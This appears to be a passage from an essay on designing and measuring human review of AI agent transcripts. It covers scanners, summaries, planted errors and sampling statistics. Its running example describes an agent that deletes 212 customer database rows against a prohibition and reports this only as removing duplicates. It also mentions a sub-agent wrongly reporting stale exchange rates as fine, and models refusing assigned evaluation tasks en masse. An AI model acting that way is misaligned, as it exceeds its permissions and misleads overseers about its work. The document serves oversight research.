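Folding did not make physicians miss more items, at least on these questions. Compared with the SOAP note, their odds of finding a requested item were 1.73 times as high with the single-column folded note and 1.66 times as high with a two-column APSO note that hid nothing, so folding may not explain the improvement. The questions also favoured the folded notes because they were about abnormal findings, which the headers listed. A physician who wanted to know whether anyone had examined the patient's feet would have had to open the section.

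Those odds leave out the examination section because the header in one folded note accidentally disagreed with the text beneath it. Physicians did much worse on that note, and Belden and colleagues describe how trust eroded once a physician discovered the mismatch.

On a transcript screen, software should therefore build the header by comparing the text directly. If an agent opens a settings file for the ninth time, the header could read "same as turn 210 except line 14" and show the changed line. A header written by a language model, such as "checks settings again", might hide the one change that matters. Showing when a folded passage first appeared would also help, because a stale line like "will obtain MRI" never shows up as a difference.

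### Summaries and checklists

Summaries shorten a transcript much more than folding does, but the reviewer then depends on what they include. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people finished answers from a web agent, along with summaries in three designs. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in sequence. A short text justified the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. The third design listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside the requirements the agent had met.

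| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on a wrong answer | 7.1 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 9.0 minutes |

The first row corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each design was used with different tasks, so the requirements list may have had easier ones. People also spent the most time with it and went back to the agent's original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some of its advantage may therefore come from extra reading.

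The flowchart's poor result fits the earlier finding that people accept wrong answers when the process looks reasonable, since a flowchart shows little except the process. Several people found the requirements list hard to follow because it wasn't tied to the order of events.

For the third study, the researchers put the list and the trace on one screen. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it and a yellow question mark if its status was unknown. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled to the matching step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this screen and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

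| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when rightly accepting (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when wrongly accepting (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small rise in accuracy came entirely from cases where the answer was right. With the new screen, people caught the same number of errors, but somewhat faster.

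The researchers express such differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores and then corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For confidence in wrongly accepted answers:

(4.82 − 3.64) ÷ 1.34 ≈ 0.88

0.88 × 0.96 (small-sample correction) ≈ 0.85

This effect is large but uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. For the time saved in recognising errors, *g* was −0.65 (interval −1.54 to 0.12), so that improvement could be due to chance.

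The table also shows that confidence became less informative. With the old screen, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. With the new one, they were about equally confident either way. A team that used reviewers' confidence to decide which work to check again would have lost a useful signal.

The ticks may have caused this, because the researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a tick. Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the screens. In ordinary work, where people check less, the new screen might help more or mislead more.

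A builder could take each requirement's status from tool outputs instead of the agent's statements, and leave an item blank until the reviewer has opened the evidence. Nobody has tested whether this would keep reviewers from becoming overconfident.

Reviewers may not follow links to the evidence, though the links are worth having and NYU Langone added them to its AI drafts. In the experiment by Emén and colleagues, physicians opened an average of 5.8 links for the first patient, 2.0 for the second and 0.9 for the third. They may have grown tired, or learned to trust the summaries. The intensive-care physicians who received unsafe advice likewise paid little attention to the explanations beside it.

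### Scanners and timelines

Scanners are programs, often language models, that search or label transcripts before a person reads them. Docent, from the AI research organisation Transluce, is interactive: a language-model assistant helps the user explore a collection of transcripts and look for patterns. Inspect Scout supplies more basic machinery, which puts transcripts into a common form, runs scanners over them and stores the results. Transect builds on Inspect Scout to produce a report on a long run. Applied to the retailer's run from earlier, it would work like this:

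1. Transect numbers each output of the agent as a turn. The agent's first look at the folder might be turn 2, and the deletion of the database rows turn 118.
2. The user selects the run and supplies a fixed list of labels, such as "diagnosing", "editing code" and "changing data", with a definition of each.
3. Structural scanners copy facts straight from the log, including compactions, messages from people and the number of tokens in each turn.
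4. Judged scanners ask one or more language models to divide the run into phases and label them from the list.
5. Transect stores the results in tables, with a record of which model made each judgement.
6. The report shows the labels and events on one timeline. Clicking on "changing data" takes the reviewer to turn 118.

A reviewer could then see that a compaction came shortly before the agent changed the data, and open both events. In an ordinary transcript, the two might be thirty pages apart.

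The user can have one model label the run several times, or several models label it separately. Another model can then recheck the uncertain labels and a random sample of the rest. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement does not show that a label is right. If three models read the sub-agent's report that the exchange rates are fine, they may all label the rates as verified.

Simpler methods can find a lot before a model labels any transcripts. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* describes the UK AI Security Institute's full set of 6,390 transcripts, from nine models making ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts, then measured the length of every transcript. About 30% of one model's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. The model entered most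 of these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

A keyword search then confirmed these refusals. It also found the 10% refusal rate mentioned earlier, which belonged to a different model.

The researchers used a language model only for a subset of transcripts and for vaguer behaviour, such as giving up politely. The model checked one message at a time for a particular statement, which was more reliable than giving it the whole transcript. Scanning 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 would cost around £2,100.

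A scanner that works message by message can't connect events that are far apart. It could find the deletion in the retailer's run, but it could not link it to the manager's prohibition a hundred turns earlier. The institute's scanner also did not receive the models' tool calls or reasoning, so it could not have found a problem that appeared only there.

Measured error rates for these tools are hard to find. The institute spot-checked positive and negative results but gives no error rate, and says that statistical validation would have been better. In one example from Transluce's announcement of Docent, the tool found that an agent had tried to use software packages missing from its test environment. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. This shows that Docent found a real fault, but not how many others it missed. Neither organisation reports comparing reviewers working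 with and without a scanner.

False alarms matter as much as misses when time is short. Suppose that a run has 1,000 turns, five of which contain a real problem, and that a scanner flags four of those five but also 5% of the harmless turns:

False alarms: 995 × 0.05 ≈ 50

Time to check all 54 flags at 30 seconds each: 27 minutes

Only four of the 54 flags would be real, and a reviewer who had dismissed twenty false ones in a row could easily dismiss the next real one. If the scanner flagged only 1% of harmless turns, the reviewer would have 14 flags to check in seven minutes. A scanner that misses slightly more real problems may therefore be worth accepting if it raises far fewer false alarms.

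### The passages left unmarked

Highlighting one passage implies that the reader can skip the others. One intern who tried the highlighting tool warned that it could mislead "because it's saying that's the only change". Of the interns' comments on how the tool affected their attention, five were favourable and four were unfavourable.

The effect can be put in numbers. Suppose that a reviewer without highlights reads 20% of a transcript's passages, chosen more or less at random. With highlights, the reviewer reads 90% of the marked passages and only 5% of the rest. If *h* is the share of problems that fall in marked passages, the chance that the reviewer reads a given problem is:

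0.9*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*) = 0.05 + 0.85*h*

If the highlighter marks 80% of problems, the chance rises from 20% to 73%. With these invented figures, highlighting helps overall if it marks more than about 18% of problems.

But for a problem it does not mark, the chance falls from 20% to 5%. Unmarked problems are likely to be new or unusual, and selection would make them a growing share of the problems that remain.

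Highlights are still worth using, but this is a reason to limit what reviewers infer from them. Farri and colleagues found that people missed fewer items with highlighting, although they did not separate misses of highlighted information from misses of unhighlighted information. The screen could also show what the scanner searched for, with a message such as: "Searched for deletions and web access; did not search for invented data." This would be less misleading than a timeline with no highlights, which a reviewer might take as proof that nothing is wrong.

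### Stops, rotation and gaps

A forced stop makes the reviewer do something before the screen shows more, much as the intensive-care physicians had to choose a dose before seeing the AI's advice. A review screen could show the task and ask the reviewer what a correct result must include before revealing the agent's answer.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest combining their screen with such measures but did not test the combination. They cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, whose title says that forcing people to think can reduce their overreliance on AI. Stops take time, and people who see too many will click through them, as they do with permission requests. One or two per review, at the points where a mistake would do the most harm, are probably more useful than one on every page.

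Rotation directs reviewers to different neglected parts of the record from one review to the next, ideally at random. One review might include a sub-agent log, and the next a long tool output or the clean-up at the end.

Rotating the layout as well would be a mistake, because the residents were slowest when the order of sections kept changing. The screen could keep a panel for random passages in the same place and change only the passages. Putting the panel near the top would also use the menu effect, since it will probably attract more readers there than a link at the bottom would. No trial appears to have measured how much rotating the passages helps.

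What the agent did not do is hardest to display. Participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to know what the agent had searched for without success and which sources it had ignored. One participant preferred the requirements list because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two designs made the result look more certain than it was.

Software can produce some of this from the log by listing failed searches, pages that did not load, files the agent only partly opened, and instructions with no matching action. For the earlier aquarium task, an entry might be "youth ticket price: not found, estimated".

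Such a list still depends on someone knowing what to expect. If the agent never looked for a discount, the log contains no failed search for one. One participant in the third study could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete. Reviewers who know the subject can add expected steps before the review, but others will have to look outside the transcript.

### A 30-minute review

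The layout below combines these choices for the manager in the retailer's run, who has half an hour to decide whether to accept the work.

| Minutes | On the screen | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | The original instructions, with the answer hidden | Writes down what must be true of a good result and what would be unacceptable |
| 3–6 | The agent's final summary beside the manager's list | Marks each item as reported, contradicted or not mentioned |
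| 6–12 | Every action that changed something outside the agent, taken from the log | Opens the edit to the script and the deletion of 212 rows |
| 12–15 | The compaction summary beside the earlier instructions | Looks for instructions that have disappeared |
| 15–20 | Failed searches, missing sources and assumptions | Opens the two failed currency requests and the turns after them |
| 20–24 | Up to eight scanner flags, with the most serious first | Spends about 30 seconds on each |
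| 24–28 | Two unflagged passages chosen at random, one from the sub-agent's log | Reads both in full |
| 28–30 | A list of everything still unopened | Accepts the work, rejects it or asks for more time, and records why |

At minute 2, the manager would probably write down that the customer database must stay untouched. The list of actions at minute 6 then shows the deletion, which the final summary had described only as removing duplicates. The compaction summary shows how the agent lost the instruction. At minute 15, the manager learns about the outdated exchange rates, because the list comes from the failed requests and not from the sub-agent's report that all was well.

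At an ordinary reading speed, the random passages come to about 950 words, or roughly two pages. They are unlikely to reveal a one-off problem in this run, but over many reviews they would show whether the scanner keeps missing something.

No one has tested this layout, and the timings are estimates. Six minutes for two important actions is tight, since people in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took nearly four minutes to recognise a single wrong answer even with the faster screen. The physicians observed by Emén and colleagues kept the opening overview on screen for about two minutes and finished a whole review in 24 minutes on average.

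The layout also depends on what the log records. If the agent had deleted the rows by running a script called "tidy", a list of commands would show only the script's name. The software would have to record the deletion itself, which may require a separate log from the database.

Someone investigating the missing rows would start with the list of actions and could ignore the random passages. For the six-day research run, a reviewer could read about 7,000 of the nearly ten million words in half an hour. The list at minute 28 would contain almost the entire record, so the reviewer should ask for more time.

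## Measuring what a review team catches

A team that used the half-hour layout for a month could not tell from its own records whether the layout worked well, because those records list only the problems that reviewers found. The team can estimate how often reviewers miss problems by planting known errors in its transcripts, as researchers did with the drafted replies to patients and the synthetic cancer records.

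### Planting known problems

The team starts by dividing transcripts into zones that reviewers probably treat differently, such as final answers, tool outputs and sub-agent logs. Someone outside the review team then copies some real transcripts and puts one planted problem into each copy. In the retailer's run, a plant in the tool outputs could be a test report that lists three tests as skipped, followed by a final summary stating that all tests passed. The same person mixes the copies into ordinary work in random order and keeps a private list of them. Afterwards, the team counts how many plants the reviewers reported in each zone. The results might look like these invented ones:

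| Zone | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 40 | 34 | 85% | 71% to 93% |
| Tool outputs | 40 | 12 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| Sub-agent logs | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 3% to 20% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. Forty plants are a small sample, and a team that would catch 30% of such problems in the long run could easily catch 9 or 15 of a particular 40. The interval contains every long-run rate that would make the actual result unsurprising. If *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of plants and *z* is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), then:

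centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the tool outputs, the centre is 0.318 and the margin is 0.137, so the interval is 18% to 45%. The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give a lower bound below zero for the sub-agent logs.

The intervals for final answers and tool outputs are far apart, so the difference between those zones is almost certainly real. But the formula treats the 40 results as independent. If five reviewers handled eight plants each and four of them never open tool outputs, the results depend mostly on five people's habits, and the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

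The 41% average across the three zones is not very useful, because real problems won't be spread evenly across them. If 10% of real problems were in final answers, 30% in tool outputs and 60% in sub-agent logs, the team would catch only 22% overall.

Next, the team changes the screen or the instructions and repeats the test with new plants. It is best to randomly assign reviewers to the new screen or the old one over the same weeks, because practice alone may raise the catch rate. Suppose reviewers with the new screen catch 20 of 40 plants in tool outputs, and the others catch 12 of 40. A gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time even if the screen made no difference. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 30% to 50%, the team would need about 93 plants per group. It should also check the other zones, since reviewers who spend longer on tool outputs may read the final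 answers less carefully.

Catch rates should also come with a count of false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on scientific papers and reports both. The checker found 60% of 90 injected mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged in a separate set of papers. Its catch rate ranged from 53.8% for faulty cross-references to 66.7% for faulty formulas, but with only 90 mistakes in four categories, the difference could easily be due to chance.

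Planting several problems in one transcript saves effort, but planting only one is safer, because finding one problem could make a reviewer stop looking for others or look harder. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) put four errors of random severity into each paper and found no clear sign that the severity of one error affected whether AI reviewers detected another. Because every paper contained four errors, the test could not show whether the presence of other errors affects detection, and people may react differently from AI reviewers.

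### Sampling real runs

Plants measure the reviewers. To learn how often agents cause real problems, someone has to read real runs, and for rare problems the numbers are discouraging. If one run in 1,000 has a problem, the chance that 200 randomly chosen runs include at least one is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

To raise that chance to 95%, the team needs *n* runs such that 0.999ⁿ = 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

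If readers catch only half of the problems, the chance of finding one in a given run falls to one in 2,000, and the team needs to read about 5,990 runs. At half an hour each, that is 75 working weeks.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate which failure rates a series of clean checks can rule out. After *k* checks without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or roughly 3 ÷ *k*. A team that reads 200 runs and finds no failures can therefore say only that the rate is probably below 1.5%, which is 15 times the true rate in this example. If its readers catch half of all problems, the limit is about 3%.

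The measured error rate also depends on who or what reads the notes and on what counts as an error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a comparison in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes and a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. It also cites a test in which the error rate one AI judge reported for 100 notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the definition of an error changed. A team should settle on a definition before it starts and report who or what did the reading.

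Choosing runs less randomly makes it much easier to find a problem. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs have a problem and that the agent deleted files in 500 of the runs, including 8 of those 10. A team has time to read 200 runs. It could choose them all at random. It could stratify, which means dividing the runs into groups and sampling each at its own rate, here 150 of the runs with deletions and 50 of the others. Or it could read the 200 runs that a scanner rates most suspicious. The scanner figures below assume that those 200 include 7 of the 10 problem runs.

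| Selection | Problem runs included, on average | Chance of including at least one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2 | 18% | Mostly uneventful reading |
| Stratified | 2.4 | 94% | Depends on choosing useful groups |
| Scanner-led | 7 | 100% | No information about the runs the scanner passed over |

Stratified samples need a correction before the team can estimate an overall rate. If readers find problems in two of the 150 runs with deletions and none of the other 50, the raw rate is 1%. But each of the 150 represents 3.3 runs, so the estimate is about 7 problem runs in 10,000, or 0.07%. This estimate is uncertain because finding no problems in 50 runs without deletions can't rule out a problem rate of nearly 6% among such runs.

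Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend sampling rare but important categories at a higher rate. They also suggest reading transcripts that ended near a limit, transcripts with tool errors, and successes with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut. When they searched cybersecurity transcripts for refusals, they began with the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". These found a few cases, but reading by hand turned up clear refusals that contained none of them.

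Scanner-led selection finds the most problems per hour, so most reading time should probably go to the runs it picks. Reading a smaller random sample of the runs the scanner did not flag is the only one of these methods that can reveal what the scanner misses.

### Estimating what nobody found

Two reviewers who read the same transcripts independently can estimate how many problems both of them missed. Suppose that Ana finds 12 problems, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Ben found 6 of Ana's 12, which suggests that he catches about half of all problems. If his 10 are half, there are 20 altogether:

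12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If Ana and Ben had found 7 problems in common instead of 6, the estimate would be about 2 unseen problems, and if they had found 5 in common, it would be 7.

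A more serious difficulty is that the method assumes Ben's chance of finding a problem doesn't depend on whether Ana found it. Usually it does, because some problems are easier for everyone. Suppose there are 10 easy problems, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 10 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 10 problems and they share 8.2, so the formula gives a total of about 12 instead of 20. The review looks almost complete because the two lists overlap so much.

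In the extreme case, reviewers share a blind spot. If the transcripts contain 15 more problems in sub-agent logs that neither Ana nor Ben opens, their lists don't change. The formula still estimates 20 problems with 4 unseen, when there are really 35 with 19 unseen. Adding a third reader with the same habits would narrow the estimate's margin of error without correcting the estimate.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Combining different reviewers can therefore help a lot. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak knew about these seven only because the errors were planted, and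 in an ordinary review, comparing the systems' lists could not have revealed them.

The second reader should therefore work differently from the first, for example by starting with the sub-agent logs or by listing the expected steps before opening the transcript. Errors planted in every zone, including some omissions, then show whether there is still a zone that both readers overlook.

How many problems a team misses also depends on how it combines its reviewers' verdicts. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgements of each image usually reduced misses, but not when the target appeared in only 10% of images and individuals missed it more than half the time. If each of five independent reviewers misses 60% of problems, a majority vote misses 68%. If a single objection is enough to trigger a second look, the five miss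 only 8%, but the team then has to check every reviewer's false alarms.

### Why people miss rare problems more often

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

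Fleck and Mitroff soon replicated the result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* and proposed a fairly harmless explanation. Twenty young adults searched for tools among pictures of toys, birds and other objects. Half could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
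| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses were slips. People had got used to pressing the "absent" key, pressed it too soon, and knew it at once.

Slips can't be the whole explanation, because later research found the effect under many conditions. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity did not reliably change how well people could tell targets from other objects, but it made them demand more evidence before answering "present". This shift was large (Hedges' *g* of 1.80). Small studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true average is probably lower, but the direction was consistent.

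Boredom may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) regularly interrupted 60 people as they searched for the letter T and asked whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses. This surprising result comes from one experiment and relies on people noticing and admitting that their minds had wandered.

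People seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare, even if they often find other kinds. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in the smartphone game Airport Scanner. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. By analogy, a reviewer who often finds sloppy code might still be poor at noticing invented data if it is rare.

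Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including splitting the picture in two and making people wait before they answer. In one, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at, but they searched no more thoroughly. This suggests that the list of unopened material at the end of the 30-minute layout may not make reviewers more thorough, although a reviewer deciding whether to open a log has more time to think than someone scanning a picture.

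### False threats at airports

Airports use planted problems every day. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was false. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training. Many countries require such a system, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

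The false threats mainly served to train and test screeners, but they may also help screeners find real threats by making threats seem more common. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched for letters. In the first experiment, 10% of 250 ordinary displays contained the target. Adding 50 displays with a target, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

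But when people searched for two letters and every planted target was the same letter, they found more of that letter and no more of the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain the result. A team that plants only deleted files may therefore train its reviewers to look for deleted files. The planted problems should cover every kind the team cares about, and a good score on them is weak evidence that reviewers catch other kinds.

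Evidence from professional work is mixed on whether adding targets improves detection. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners were better at finding threats during a run of bags that contained many, and the improvement lasted into the next set, when threats were rare again. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms in earlier laboratory work.

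Planted problems may make reviewers more alert, which is useful but can also bias the measured catch rate. If 1,000 runs contain one real problem and the team adds 40 planted ones, the share of runs with a problem rises from 0.1% to about 4%. The test may therefore overstate how much reviewers catch in months without planted problems.

### From pictures to text

Nearly all of this research used pictures that people judged in seconds. Someone reading a transcript for half an hour is unlikely to approve it by accidentally pressing the wrong button. Boredom and the expectation that nothing is wrong seem more likely to carry over to transcripts, because they do not depend on the material being visual.

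There is less direct evidence from text. In *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021), people sorted real emails from phishing messages. The results suggest that both a heavy email load and a low share of phishing can influence people's decisions. But people detected phishing at close to chance throughout, which left little room to measure how much worse they do when phishing is rare.

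Rarity could also make reviewers report too many problems. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified items along a continuous scale without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened their definition of it. Transcript reviewers who seldom see a serious problem and get no feedback might likewise start to report trivial ones. In searches for pictures, however, feedback after every answer made the low-prevalence effect larger, perhaps because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. So it may be better to give reviewers feedback on the planted problems than to confirm every clean run.

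A team could test the effect on its own reviewers by giving one group a plant in every 10 transcripts and another group a plant in every 50. To see 40 plants, the first group would have to review 400 transcripts and the second 2,000.

### Making the test fair and safe

Planted problems are often easier to spot than real ones, which may be as subtle as a plausible figure from the wrong month. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the 100 planted errors resemble those in real papers. A team can base its plants on problems it found late or by accident. It can also ask an outsider to guess, without checking any facts, which of several transcripts contains a plant. If the outsider guesses well, the plants are too obvious.

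Reviewers may also learn to recognise signs that a problem was planted rather than the problem itself. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that projected threats sometimes looked unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible scenes. The equivalent in a transcript would be a timestamp out of order, or an agent that carries on as though the planted result were not there. The person planting a problem therefore has to edit every later passage that depends on it. If the catch rate for planted problems climbs month after month but reviewers report no more real problems than before, they may have learned the planter's style.

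If a planted problem stays in a real record, someone might repair a fault that never existed, warn a customer about it, or train a scanner on a false example. The team should therefore plant problems only in copies, and not act on a transcript containing one until it has revealed the plant. Its private list should record the location of each planted problem so that a program can confirm afterwards that none remains.

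Reviewers should know that the tests happen, but not when. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. That seems wise, since reviewers who fear for their jobs have a reason to look for planted problems instead of real ones.

### Time, approvals and confidence

Most teams already have numbers that are easier to collect, such as how long reviewers spend, how many runs they approve and how sure they feel. None of these can replace a catch rate. Confidence was a poor guide for the programmers who missed silent defects, but it can still be useful alongside test results. Coney suggests treating high confidence with low accuracy as a warning sign.

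Approval counts measure activity, which can be high even when a reviewer is thinking very little. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their programming experiment, one regular AI user said that even a long session could be mindless if it consisted mostly of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

Review time can mislead, because a slow reviewer may be thorough or distracted, and a fast one may be expert or careless. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft, which contains two wrong figures. One checks the draft against the sources and corrects both figures in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. In an experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a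 wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment shows that a review can get faster simply because the reviewer checks less and misses more, though it doesn't show how people would behave.

Lijo's remedy is to have someone check the finished work blind, without knowing how the worker produced it, and to report time saved and extra errors together. Suppose that a new way of working saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors in every 100 tasks:

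18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes

The change is worthwhile only if a missed error takes less than ten hours to fix. Fixing a wrong colour on a slide almost certainly takes less time than that, but restoring 212 deleted rows to a customer database could take longer.
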